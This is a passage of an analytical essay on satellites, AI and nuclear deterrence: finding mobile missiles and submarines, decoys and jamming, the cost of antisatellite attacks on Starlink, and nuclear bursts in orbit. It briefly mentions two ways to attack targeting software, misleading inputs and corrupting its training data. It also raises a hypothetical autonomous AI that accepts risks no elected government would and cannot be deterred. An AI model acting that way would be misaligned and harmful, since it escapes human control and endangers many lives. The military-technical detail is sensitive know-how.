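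- A launcher driving at right angles to the line of sight vanishes, because it is moving neither toward the radar nor away from it. On a straight road at 20 km/h, this lasts up to 100 seconds. If it happens at a busy intersection, the radar may not be able to tell which of the vehicles that reappear is the launcher.
- A cover with flat, slightly tilted sides reflects most of the radar beam away from the satellite. If this cuts the cross-section to 2 m², the system needs 50 satellites for the same coverage. At 0.2 m² it needs 200, and at the theoretical limit of 0.01 m² it needs 2,139.

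Li thought that a system of 200 satellites would be too expensive. Glaser and Fetter estimated that covering China's missile areas with radar satellites would cost $100 billion or more, and they did not expect the cost to fall much. Starlink's size makes these judgments look outdated. A radar satellite needs more power than an internet relay and probably costs a good deal more, but building 200 no longer seems unrealistic. Having more satellites also makes it more likely that at least one has a clear view between the buildings.

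Glaser and Fetter foresaw that cheap camera satellites would make hiding harder. They thought the United States might soon photograph the whole Earth almost continuously in daylight and clear weather, which would push Chinese crews to move at night or under cloud. They still judged China's mobile missiles highly survivable if the launchers left their bases with nuclear warheads early in a crisis, fired from sites the Americans had not identified, and took care to avoid detection. In peacetime, according to the reports they used, China kept the launchers in garrison and stored the warheads separately. An attacker could therefore use satellites to see when the missiles were about to leave, and a surprise attack would catch most of them at known bases.

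Experience in war mostly favors the side hiding its missiles. Glaser and Fetter report that in 1991 American aircraft flew roughly 1,000 sorties over six weeks against about 30 Iraqi launchers without one confirmed kill, while Iraq fired 88 missiles. But the Chinese missile they studied is easier to spot than an Iraqi Scud because it is ten times heavier and travels with a convoy. In 1991 American forces also found Scud launchers several times, but not precisely enough for conventional weapons, and a nuclear warhead would not need the same precision. Lieber and Press argued that American sensors had improved greatly since then. The Iran war partly supports their argument, since American forces did destroy launchers, but the leaked estimates put the results far below 95%.

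Lieber and Press made their most detailed case about North Korea, where they mapped how much of the road network American sensors could observe. As Ludvik points out, they conceded in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

### Submarines

A submarine defeats almost everything a satellite can use. Radar waves 3 cm long penetrate only a few millimeters of seawater. Blue-green light goes deepest, but it too fades quickly:

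fraction remaining = e^(−k × distance through water)

In very clear ocean water, the attenuation coefficient k is about 0.04 per meter. Laser light that travels down to a submarine at 100 m and back passes through 200 m of water, so only e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%, remains. The return is weaker still because a dark hull reflects little of the light that reaches it. For a submarine at 200 m, the water alone leaves about one part in nine million. In murky coastal water, k can be five times higher or more.

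Satellites might instead look for traces on the surface. A moving submarine raises surface waves, but their height shrinks with the submarine's depth roughly as e^(−g × depth / speed²), where g is 9.8 m/s². For a submarine 100 m down at 20 knots, the factor is about one ten-thousandth. Missile submarines patrol slowly to stay quiet, and at 5 knots the factor is e⁻¹⁴⁸, making the waves too small for any instrument to detect.

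Submarines also create internal waves, which travel along the boundaries between warm and cold layers of water. These waves can change the roughness of the surface, and radar satellites regularly image natural ones. Better software might be able to pick out a submarine's waves, but there is no good public evidence that anyone can do this reliably with a slow, deep boat. Patrol aircraft can detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field from a few hundred meters away, but this doesn't work from orbit, because the effect falls with the cube of the distance and is a billion times weaker at 500 km than at 500 m.

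Satellites can photograph submarines in port and show when one has left. They may also detect a mast above the water or a radio transmission. If the submarine then travels at 10 km/h through open sea, it could be anywhere in an area of 181,000 km² after one day and almost 9 million km² after a week.

The rest of the search depends mostly on sound, which travels much farther through water than light or radio. Navies listen with microphones on the seabed, arrays towed by ships, buoys dropped by aircraft, and attack submarines that follow a boat from its home waters. If one sensor can hear a quiet submarine from 5 km away, it covers about 79 km², and covering the area where the submarine could be after one day would take around 2,300 sensors. Satellites could relay the sensors' reports, but an actor would still need sensors in the water.

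A navy can avoid having to search for a submarine by following it from port. Lieber and Press say that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But navies keep the performance of their current submarines and sensors secret, and Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press had to rely on the old Soviet case. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking the American submarine force vulnerable. Missing a submarine is also worse than missing a missile truck, since one American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each.

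### What AI adds to the search

Much of the hope for AI lies in combining data from different sensors. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 other large trucks. Software that uses only images recognizes 99% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other trucks for launchers. It flags 99 launchers and 1,000 other trucks, so about nine in ten alarms are false.

The attacker could add a second sensor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the attacker counts only trucks that both sensors flag, false alarms fall to 10, but it catches only 98 launchers. If it counts trucks that either sensor flags, it catches practically all 100 but gets 2,000 false alarms. A disarming strike requires both very few misses and few false alarms, so the attacker would need more sensors or much longer observation. AI could help a lot by following each truck for weeks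 and noticing where it parks, who guards it and what travels with it.

In 2017 Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, doubted in Inside Science that anyone could combine so much satellite data very reliably and deliver it in time. The volume of data is a weaker objection now that Maven sorts detections from many sources during a war. Reliability is still a problem, as the school in Minab showed.

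Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, agree that machine learning could help to locate launchers and submarines, but stress that a disarming strike needs their locations in real time. A state hiding these weapons would also have strong reason to try two methods the paper describes: fooling image-recognition software with deliberately misleading inputs and corrupting the data used to train it.

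It has older methods too:

- **Decoys:** Combining sensors works well only if their errors are independent, and a good decoy tries to fool all of them together with the right shape, heat and radio traffic. If a country has four convincing decoys for each launcher, the attacker needs five times as many weapons.
- **Tunnels:** Satellites can spot the digging. The National Interest's *North Korea's Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* lists debris piles, power lines and suitably wide roads as clues. Watching the entrances tells an attacker less about which tunnel holds a missile, especially if a launcher can leave by another exit.
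- **Jamming and radio silence:** A state can jam radar satellites or attack them. It can also send its orders over land lines or in very short bursts, which Glaser and Fetter suggest as a defense against satellites that listen for radio signals. Jamming works less well against a large constellation with many kinds of sensor.
- **Dispersal:** Launchers spread over a larger area force the attacker to watch more road. But each convoy that leaves its base exposes itself for a while, and the other side may read the movement as preparation for war.
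- **Launch on warning:** A state can decide to fire when it detects incoming missiles, before they land. This makes the search almost irrelevant, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

Cheap satellites and better software make mobile missiles easier to find on open roads. They help much less with finding missiles in tunnels and very little with finding submarines. A rich country can combine all of these defenses, while a poor one with a dozen launchers and no quiet submarines has fewer options. Lieber and Press also expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen, and so does Ludvik.

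A very capable AI might also invent a new way of searching. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry about breakthroughs that would prevent the United States from responding to an attack. They knew of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority. But they are concerned that the United States could not quickly replace its Columbia-class missile submarines if someone found a way to detect them. The Navy began building the first in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century.

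They count the detection of undersea vehicles among the problems where AI can try thousands of ideas because each one takes little effort to check. That seems optimistic. Simulations are easy to run, but nobody would launch a disarming strike that relied on a method untested on real submarines at sea, and such tests take time and may be hard to hide.

### How much certainty deterrence needs

A country may not need a guaranteed second strike to deter a nuclear attack. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) modeled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured", and inferred that Chinese leaders set a very low bar for effective deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China only has to keep its opponent from being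 confident of complete success.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the optimists' position that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. The earlier arithmetic shows why they might be right. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still face a 63% chance that at least one survived. Ludvik adds that great powers able to disarm a small nuclear state have considered it in several crises, but none has done so. Conventional forces, allies, norms and geography all helped to restrain them.

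Wu's last case is from 2010, before the large satellite constellations and modern AI. In a talk, Wu (2019) said the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. China's new silo fields support that judgment.

This kind of deterrence depends on the attacker caring about losing a city, and an AI acting on its own might not. Generous and colleagues warn that such a system might be impossible to deter or threaten. It would presumably care about its data centers and power supply, which a surviving missile could hit, but it might accept risks that no elected government would.

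### Why a false belief can be dangerous

Suppose a government fears that its enemy is about to strike. Let p be the probability it assigns to an attack. If the attack comes, having waited costs the government L, because the strike destroys weapons that it could have used. If no attack was coming, firing first costs C, the price of starting a needless nuclear war. Firing looks better than waiting when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

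p > C / (C + L)

Let C be 100. If the government thinks its weapons are well hidden, L might be 10, and it would have to be more than 91% sure of an attack before firing. If it thinks satellites have found nearly everything, L might be 90, and the threshold drops to 53%. These numbers are illustrative, and real leaders don't decide by formula. But L depends on how vulnerable the government believes its weapons are, not on whether the enemy's satellites can really find them.

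Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports the related argument that small nuclear states have an incentive to "go early and go massively" in a crisis. Less drastic responses could also be dangerous. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that growing American capabilities could push China to expand its arsenal or adopt launch on warning. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that fear losing their second-strike capability to be the most willing to accept risky automation, including in the systems that pass on launch orders.

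Li also warned that if the United States claimed it could track every Chinese launcher, its own leaders might believe this and take risks over Taiwan that they would otherwise avoid. China might believe it too and start mounting nuclear warheads on missiles it had previously moved around unarmed, which would make accidents and theft more likely. Both could happen even if the claim were false and the satellites lost track of the launchers at every busy intersection.

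Li recommended talks between American and Chinese experts, so that neither country based its policy on an exaggerated idea of what the satellites could do. But to prove that its satellites cannot follow the launchers, the United States would have to explain how the satellites lose track of them, and China could use that explanation to hide its missiles better.

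## Large constellations against weapons that kill one satellite at a time

An actor that depends on satellites has to keep them working when a rival attacks them. CSIS's panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) recounts that the United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests. When armed forces relied on a few large satellites, a handful of weapons that each destroy one satellite could have ended a whole service. A constellation of thousands gives the attacker far more targets, and each satellite costs little to replace.

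### Three networks and what they cost

At the start of 2019, there were fewer than 2,000 active satellites (Space Daily, *At the start of 2019, fewer than 2,000 active satellites circled Earth*, 2026). Starlink alone now has about 11,200. SpaceX's next model, V3, flies on Starship, which has carried 52 of these satellites so far and can carry about 60 at a time (Wall, *A vision of the future*, Space.com, 2026). Elon Musk, the company's founder, wants roughly 100,000 satellites in the new network.

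Starshield is SpaceX's version of Starlink for governments. The Pentagon has a $537 million contract that runs through 2027. Tech Labari's *What We Learnt About Starlink From The SpaceX IPO Documentation* cites analysts who expected Starshield to bring in $3.2 billion in 2026. Some of this business is secure service over ordinary Starlink satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office has also launched about 200 spy satellites that reportedly use the Starshield design. Clayton Swope, a space security analyst at CSIS, guessed in its *Assessing the State of the U.S. Space Industrial Base* (2026) that the civilian and government systems have a lot in common.

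The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, buys small satellites in batches. Its first operational batch, which it began launching in September 2025, consists of 126 communications satellites and 28 that track missiles. The contracts for the communications satellites came to about $1.8 billion, or $14 million per satellite.

SpaceX doesn't publish the cost of a Starlink satellite, but outside estimates for the current model are around $1 million. Live in the Future, a blog, cites estimates of $15 million and $28 million for SpaceX's own cost of a Falcon 9 launch. Tunguz, an investor, puts a launch at $67 million, which is closer to what customers pay. Space Daily reports that one Falcon 9 carried 24 Starlinks in August, so by the blog's estimates, SpaceX spends about $0.6 million to $1.2 million to launch each satellite.

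### How the service survives losses

Suppose an attacker fires 500 interceptors at a constellation of 10,000 satellites, and each has an 80% chance of destroying its target. The attack would destroy about 400 satellites, or 4%. By the footprint calculation given earlier, a user has on average about 150 satellites at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and would still have about 144 after the attack. Total capacity would also fall by 4%, which people would notice mainly in crowded areas.

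The attacker can't leave a lasting gap in coverage over one country either. If it destroyed every satellite in view of Taiwan at one moment, the gap would move on with the orbits, and other satellites would come into view within about seven minutes.

Laser links let the surviving satellites pass data to one another until it reaches a ground station somewhere safe. Without these links, a satellite can serve a user only while it also has a ground station in view, so destroying nearby ground stations would cut off the region. If every satellite has links to three neighbors and the attacker removes 4% of the network at random, a survivor has about a 1 in 16,000 chance (0.04³) of losing all three. On average, fewer than one of the 9,600 survivors would be isolated. If the attacker removed half the network, one survivor in eight would be isolated. The final hop to the user still goes by radio,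 which an enemy can jam.

Operators also keep spare satellites in orbit. A spare lacks the fuel to turn its orbital plane with its engines, but the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns every orbital plane, and does so faster at lower altitudes. At the tilt most Starlinks use, the orbital plane of a spare waiting at 350 km drifts about half a degree a day relative to the planes of satellites at 550 km. In six weeks the spare's plane can shift by 20 degrees, and the spare can then climb into a gap.

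Launching new satellites would take about as long. Replacing 400 at 24 per launch takes 17 launches. Wall counts 123 Starlink launches in 2025, one every three days, so SpaceX could make those launches in about seven weeks if it had the satellites in stock and put off its routine replacements. Starlinks last around five years, so a network of 11,200 loses about 2,240 a year to age. An attack with 500 interceptors would remove about as many satellites as nine weeks of normal aging.

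### The exchange model

A simple model compares what each side pays for one destroyed satellite:

attacker's cost per kill = cost of one weapon / chance of a kill

defender's cost per loss = cost of a new satellite + its share of a launch

States do not publish the price of antisatellite missiles. The US Navy's SM-3 costs roughly $10 million to $30 million depending on the version, and an early version destroyed a falling American satellite in 2008. The table assumes $20 million for a weapon that reaches low orbit and $40 million for one that reaches GEO, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. It uses the higher estimate of SpaceX's own launch cost for Starlink, and counts all the Space Development Agency's satellites as communications satellites.

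| Network | Defender's cost per loss | Attacker's cost per kill | Weapons needed to destroy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Starlinks | $2.2 million | $25 million | 6,250 |
| 154 Space Development Agency satellites | $17 million | $25 million | 96 |
| 6 large satellites in GEO | over $1 billion | $50 million | 4 |

Against Starlink, the attacker spends about eleven times as much as the defender. In the example, the 500 interceptors cost $10 billion and the replacements less than $0.9 billion. In GEO, the defender loses more, because the attacker pays $50 million to destroy a satellite that costs over $1 billion and takes years to build. According to a 2025 paper for the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that a Chinese test in 2013 reached about 30,000 km, close to GEO. Such a flight takes around five hours, so the defender would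 have some warning.

The Space Development Agency's batch of 154 satellites gets much less protection from its numbers than a constellation of 10,000. Its satellites cost far less than those in GEO, but fewer than a hundred weapons could destroy half of them.

A government at war might accept paying eleven times as much as its enemy, but it would still have to build the missiles. At 24 satellites per launch, SpaceX's Starlink launches in 2025 could carry about 2,950 satellites, roughly 700 more than an 11,200-satellite network loses to age in a year. To shrink the network, an attacker would have to destroy more than that surplus, which would take about 900 interceptors every year. The United States usually buys dozens of SM-3 interceptors a year. Starlink's subscribers also pay for its production line in peacetime, while a missile stockpile brings in no revenue.

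### What would reverse the result

The model changes most if one weapon can attack many satellites. The break-even number is

weapon cost / (chance of a kill × defender's cost per loss)

For a $20 million weapon against Starlink, this is 20 / (0.8 × 2.2), or about 11.4, so a reusable weapon would have to attack at least twelve satellites. A single-use weapon would have to cost less than about $1.8 million.

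A ground-based laser could attack thousands of satellites. An infrared beam from a one-meter mirror would ideally be about 1.3 meters wide at 550 km. At 100 kilowatts, it would be about 50 times as intense as sunlight at the target, before any losses in the air. If the laser cost $500 million, it would have to disable about 230 Starlinks for the value of the lost satellites to match its cost. If it needed five minutes for each, it could disable up to 288 a day in continuously clear weather, while SpaceX launched about eight a day in 2025. No country has publicly shown that it can disable satellites this way. The beam has to stay on one spot of a moving satellite through turbulent air, and destroying a communications satellite is much harder than damaging a camera that looks into the beam.

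An attacker could also do more damage by targeting the satellites with the most capacity. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, says a V3 satellite has ten times the capacity of the current V2 Mini. If the network had 10,000 V2 Minis and 1,000 V3s, the V3s would provide half its capacity, and destroying 400 of them would remove 20% of the total. PitchBook expects Starship to cut internal launch costs by about 80%, so replacements would be cheap to launch if it works as planned, but losing a V3 would remove more capacity than losing a V2 Mini.

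Replacing satellites quickly depends on a few sites on the ground. Wall reports that SpaceX stopped launching Starlinks from Florida on Falcon 9 in August 2026 and now uses only Vandenberg in California. It launched none on Falcon 9 in November, because it is moving the work to Starship. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX put Starship's delays and development at the top of the risks in its share prospectus. Destroying the launch sites or the satellite factory would prevent SpaceX from replacing satellites lost in combat. It would not shut Starlink down, since the network would lose only about a tenth of its satellites to age in the first six months.

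A flaw shared by every satellite could do far more damage than any of these weapons, because having many satellites would not protect against it. On July 24, 2025, a software failure in Starlink's core network interrupted service worldwide for about two and a half hours without damaging any satellites. An attacker who caused such a failure deliberately, perhaps by hacking, would try to make it last. Zengin (2026) warns in *Washington Shouldn’t Fly Solo on Building Space Superiority* that simply deploying larger constellations could reproduce many of the vulnerabilities they are supposed to remove. If Starlink and Starshield share software and parts, as Swope suspects, Starshield is a poor backup for Starlink.

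### The Chinese simulation with 99 satellites

In January 2025 newspapers reported that Chinese scientists had simulated an operation against Starlink. Asia Times, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that 99 Chinese satellites could approach nearly 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours, and that a computer on the ground could plan the operation in less than two minutes. EurAsian Times' *Satellite War! China “Hunts” Hundreds Of Starlink Satellites In Simulation Ops* added that the Chinese satellites might carry lasers or microwave devices. That is about 14 targets for each Chinese satellite, more than the twelve that a $20 million weapon would need to beat Starlink on cost.

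The paper appears to be *Mega-constellation situational awareness mission planning with multi-constraints* (Jiang, Mao and colleagues, 2025), although it reached its final journal issue only in September 2025. The press named its fourth author, Wu Yunhua of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Target numbers in the paper go up to at least 1,360, which fits the reported total of nearly 1,400. The figures of 99 satellites and 12 hours come from the press accounts.

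"Situational awareness" means observing satellites and working out what they are doing. Planning the observations is like scheduling 99 delivery vans when each customer is at home for only a few seconds. Asia Times says the team used an algorithm modeled on how whales hunt. Such programs start with many possible schedules and repeatedly move them toward the best found so far, with some random changes to keep the search from settling too early on a mediocre one. This kind of optimization is long established and has little to do with the language models in Maven.

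In Jiang and colleagues' results, one observing satellite has a tight schedule. Three of its viewing opportunities last 66, 13 and 7 seconds. It makes ten of the 16 possible observations in the initial plan. Each observation uses a tenth of its battery, and when the charge falls to 20%, the satellite skips four targets in a row, then resumes with a full battery.

These encounters are brief flybys. Two satellites at 500 km whose paths cross at 60 degrees pass each other at 7.6 km/s, so they move about 100 km relative to each other in 13 seconds. To stay beside its target, the attacker would have to fly in nearly the same orbital plane at the same speed. It would then lack the fuel to reach Starlinks in very different planes.

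Two satellites pass within a kilometer of each other about every 22 seconds, according to Semafor's *Chinese and Starlink satellites nearly collide in space* (2025). In December 2025 a Chinese satellite and a Starlink satellite came within about 200 meters of each other. At the CSIS event, Swope said he worries less about close passes than about a satellite that shares another's orbital plane, because it can reach the other with little fuel and usually has no ordinary reason to be there.

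The simulation therefore shows that a modest fleet could inspect a good part of Starlink quickly. That would help an attacker learn which satellites work and perhaps which matter most. To disable them during a flyby, the fleet would need a weapon that works from a distance within seconds, runs on battery power, and leaves enough energy for the next target. The reported 1,400 targets are only an eighth of today's network, so most satellites would still work, and SpaceX would have 12 hours to notice the attack.

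Huang and Han address a similar planning problem in a second Chinese study, *Task Allocation and Maneuver Planning Method of Multi-Target Flyby for Large-Scale Constellation*. Their algorithm plans how members of a constellation can fly past many pieces of space debris. Flying past debris to determine its orbit has a civilian use, but much of the method would also work for flying past satellites.

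### Other Chinese and Russian work against Starlink

Chinese researchers seem to accept the basic result of the exchange model. Asia Times reports that they consider targeting Starlink satellites one by one inefficient, and that they are looking at weapons that could affect several at once. One is a high-power microwave device that would damage electronics from orbit. It needs a lot of energy, and the satellite carrying it can overheat.

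*China's plan to stop Elon Musk's Starlink includes submarines* (Kinetz and Chen, 2025) reports that Chinese scientists have proposed lasers on submarines, sabotage of the supply chain and attack satellites with ion thrusters. A laser on a submarine could fire from unexpected places, but weather would still interfere with it and its power would be limited. Sabotage looks more dangerous to a mass-produced network, because one bad component could end up in thousands of satellites. These are research proposals, and their publication does not show that the Chinese military has adopted them.

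Jamming disrupts service in one area without damaging the satellites. Another Chinese simulation, which the South China Morning Post reported in November 2025, estimated that blocking Starlink over an area the size of Taiwan would take roughly 1,000 to 2,000 airborne jammers. Starlink is hard to jam because its terminals use narrow beams and keep switching between satellites. But the jammers only have to block the connections to users below, not defeat all 11,000 satellites, and that may be enough in a war over one island.

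Russia already uses jammers of this general kind. The Mitchell Institute paper lists the truck-mounted Tirada-2, which jams signals going up to satellites, and the Zhitel, which jams signals coming down. Russia also destroyed one of its own satellites with a Nudol missile in 2021, and Western intelligence services reportedly suspect it of developing a weapon that would release pellets into Starlink's orbits. SpaceX treats such threats as a business risk, and told investors in its prospectus that some foreign governments had publicly discussed using antisatellite weapons against Starlink (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Buried Deep in SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures*, 2026).

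### Whether orbit favors attack or defense

In the Mitchell Institute paper, retired Air Force colonel Jennifer Reeves argues that no orbit is entirely safe from Chinese attack. China has missiles that can reach low orbit and perhaps GEO, along with lasers, jammers and satellites with grappling arms. Some missiles may be on trucks, which would make them hard to find before launch. Reeves also stresses that an attacker can target ground stations and radio links as well as satellites. Her view is consistent with the physics, since even a fairly small rocket can reach a satellite in low orbit.

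The same paper also presents the case for the defender. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon, formerly the Space Force's intelligence chief, described China's network of more than 200 reconnaissance satellites as "designed to go to war and sustain a war." He thinks China built it to keep working under attack. Under the exchange model, 200 satellites seem too few for a long war unless they are very cheap or China can replace them quickly. But 50 interceptors with an 80% success rate would still leave 160 in service.

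Reeves mostly addresses whether an attacker can reach a satellite, while Gagnon addresses whether the service continues afterward. The evidence supports both claims. Individual satellites are easy to destroy, so a service that depends on six of them is very vulnerable, but one spread over 10,000 cheap satellites is very hard to stop by shooting them down one at a time. A short interruption may still be enough for an attacker, because an hour without communications could decide a naval battle even if the network recovered completely by evening.

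Large constellations make it easier to keep using orbit but harder to deny it to others, so an actor seeking orbital supremacy would benefit from them only until its rivals built their own. Chinese military researchers described a planned network of 12,992 satellites, according to Straight Arrow News' *China to launch satellite network in order to suppress Starlink*. If China completes it, the United States would face the same poor exchange rate in trying to shut China out.

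### What AI does to the costs

Faster planning gives the attacker only limited help. An attacker who can calculate a plan in two minutes can adapt when targets move, but still needs fuel, charged batteries and missiles. If AI made factories twice as productive on both sides, the prices of interceptors and satellites would both halve, and the attacker would still pay eleven times as much as the defender. To give the attacker the cost advantage through manufacturing alone, AI would have to cut the price of weapons by a factor of more than eleven while the price of Starlinks stayed the same.

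AI could also improve the interceptor's aim, but the attacker would gain little from this. Raising the chance of a kill from 80% to 100% would only reduce the cost per kill from $25 million to $20 million. The defender could gain more, because halving the chance to 40% would double the cost to $50 million. But AI is unlikely to achieve that by steering satellites out of the way. A current Starlink satellite weighs several hundred kilograms, and the force of its electric thruster is about equal to the weight of a few sheets of paper. Five minutes of thrust would move the satellite about 10 meters, which a homing missile can easily correct for.

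The defender probably gains more from using AI to manage the network. Starlink satellites already avoid predicted collisions automatically, and better software could reroute traffic, reposition spares and diagnose damaged satellites faster than human operators. People could hardly manage a network of 100,000 satellites without it. But this dependence on software also gives an attacker the largest opening. A very capable AI might find a flaw in code that every satellite runs, and using the same exploit on 10,000 satellites would take little extra effort. The defender could also use such an AI to find and fix the flaw first.

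### A company that owns most of the satellites

SpaceX has launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined, according to Wall (2026), in *Launch monster*. It also carried over 80% of all mass to orbit in 2025, according to Tunguz. Many of its rivals have to buy launches from it to put up their own satellites. SpaceX now owns the social network X as well, and it plans another constellation, Starmind, which would put AI data centers in orbit and which Musk has said will have a million spacecraft.

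Starlink's size gives SpaceX power mainly over the people who depend on it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage shut off in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, and that some troops lost contact. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. A company that can switch off an army's communications can influence a war even if it owns no weapons. SpaceX cannot stop another country from launching satellites, although researchers at East China Normal University complain that Starlink is crowding other countries out of low orbit, according to a summary in CSIS's *The U.S. Starlink Project and Its Implications*.

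States have a good deal of power over SpaceX in return. Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets there after Musk defied court orders to suspend accounts on X, and the government eventually took $3.3 million from Starlink and X, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Starlink first refused to block X for its Brazilian customers and then gave in. The United States has much more leverage, because SpaceX's main factories and launch sites are there. The US government also licenses the company's launches and radio frequencies, is one of its largest customers, and could probably order it to keep a service running in a war.

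## How nuclear bursts and debris clouds could close orbit to everyone

Having thousands of satellites protects a constellation from missiles that destroy them one at a time, but much less from an attack that harms everything in a region of orbit. A nuclear explosion in low orbit would do this, and a large enough cloud of debris would do it more slowly. Both would also ruin the attacker's own satellites, so the countries with the most reason to attack this way are those with few satellites to lose.

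### What a nuclear burst does to satellites

Near the ground, air absorbs most of a bomb's energy within meters and turns it into heat and blast. In orbit there is almost no air, so the radiation keeps going until it hits something. *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites* (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, reviews the published research on a burst at 400 km.

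At least 70% of the bomb's energy leaves as X-rays. They overheat solar panels and knock electrons loose inside a satellite, which can send damaging surges of current through its electronics. The energy thins out with distance:

X-ray energy per square meter = 0.7 × energy of the bomb / (4π × distance²)

A 15-kiloton bomb, the size of the one used on Hiroshima, delivers about 345 joules per square meter at 100 km. Sensitive electronics are at risk above roughly 0.4 joules per square meter, so the danger zone reaches 100 × √(345/0.4), or about 2,900 km, and covers 4% of the volume of low orbit. At 110 kilotons, the zone covers everything in direct view of the burst, about 20% of the volume. A larger bomb delivers more energy to the same satellites but reaches no others, because the Earth shields the rest.

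These percentages are shares of space, not of satellites, and most satellites fly in the lower part of that space, where the Earth blocks more of the view. At Starlink's altitude of about 550 km, only 13% of the orbital shell has a direct line to a burst at 400 km. If Starlink's 11,200 satellites were evenly spread, about 1,500 of them would be in that part of the shell.

The bigger danger comes later, because the bomb's radioactive remains keep emitting fast electrons and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them. These electrons spiral along the field lines toward one pole, turn back where the field grows stronger, and bounce between north and south at nearly the speed of light. They also drift eastward, so within hours they form a shell around the whole planet. Satellites that were behind the Earth during the explosion then fly through this shell repeatedly. Some of the electrons lodge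 deep inside a satellite, where charge builds up until it discharges suddenly, while others damage the crystal structure of its chips.

A satellite fails after absorbing a certain total dose of radiation. If the daily dose rises tenfold, a satellite designed to last five years lasts six months. If it rises a thousandfold, which Snyder and colleagues consider possible, the satellite lasts about two days.

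This is why quick replacement, the main strength of a large constellation, doesn't help much. A new satellite would fly into the same electrons. If their number falls at a steady rate, the operator has to wait for

mean lifetime of the electrons × ln(starting level / tolerable level)

If trapped electrons start at ten times the acceptable level and have a mean lifetime of 1.5 years, they take about three and a half years to fall to that level. If their mean lifetime is two months, they take under five months. Engineers can harden satellites against electrons and partly against X-rays, but Snyder and colleagues judge full protection too expensive for commercial operators. Researchers are studying very-low-frequency radio waves that would push the electrons down into the atmosphere, but nobody has a working system.

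### What Starfish Prime showed

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion raised electron levels in parts of low orbit by several orders of magnitude, and the trapped electrons had a mean lifetime of about 1.5 years. Scientists had expected little effect on the natural radiation belts, according to National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*.

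Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* reports that the explosion damaged at least six satellites, including a Soviet one, and that all of them eventually failed. The explosion also blew out hundreds of streetlights in Hawaii, because gamma rays hitting the upper atmosphere produced an electromagnetic pulse below.

The 1962 test is a poor guide to how many satellites would fail now, because few were in orbit then and their designers knew little about radiation. Modern commercial satellites may not be much tougher, though. Snyder and colleagues cite evidence that such satellites have become less resistant to radiation over time.

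### What US officials have said about Russia

In February 2024 the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee publicly warned of a serious threat but did not name it. White House spokesman John Kirby then said that Russia was pursuing a space-based antisatellite capability. He said that Russia had not deployed it and that nobody was in immediate danger, but he would not say whether it was nuclear. TRT World's *US says Russia obtained 'troubling' anti-satellite weapon* reports that the Kremlin called the claim a ruse to win votes for aid to Ukraine.

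That spring John Plumb, who had been responsible for space policy at the Pentagon, told Congress that a strong enough nuclear burst in the right place could keep new satellites out of low orbit for up to a year. *Venäjä rakentaa ydinasetta avaruuteen*, from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset, recounts his testimony and the annual threat assessment of March 2025, in which the intelligence agencies said outright that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The agencies also pointed to a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022, officially to test equipment under radiation.

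The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) repeated the finding in October 2026, according to David's *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026). General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, had been more guarded in April, citing reports that the Russians were "potentially thinking about" putting such a weapon in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Space Command Leader Concerned Russia Developing a Nuclear Anti-Satellite Weapon* (2026). None of these officials said that Russia had already put one in orbit, and the evidence behind their statements is secret. In 2024, Russia vetoed a UN resolution that reaffirmed the treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia’s counterspace developments and weapons of mass destruction*.

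### How far the damage estimates differ

At the high end, a commentary from the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, predicts that a burst would destroy practically everything in low orbit in under a week and leave more than 10,000 dead satellites. *Resilience from Above* (Garretson, 2026) puts the time for this destruction at a week in one passage and a month in another, followed by about a year and a half in which new satellites could not survive. Garretson is a senior fellow at the same council, so the two estimates are probably not independent. Officials quoted by Fortune (2025) said that Russia intends its weapon to take out virtually every satellite in low orbit at once.

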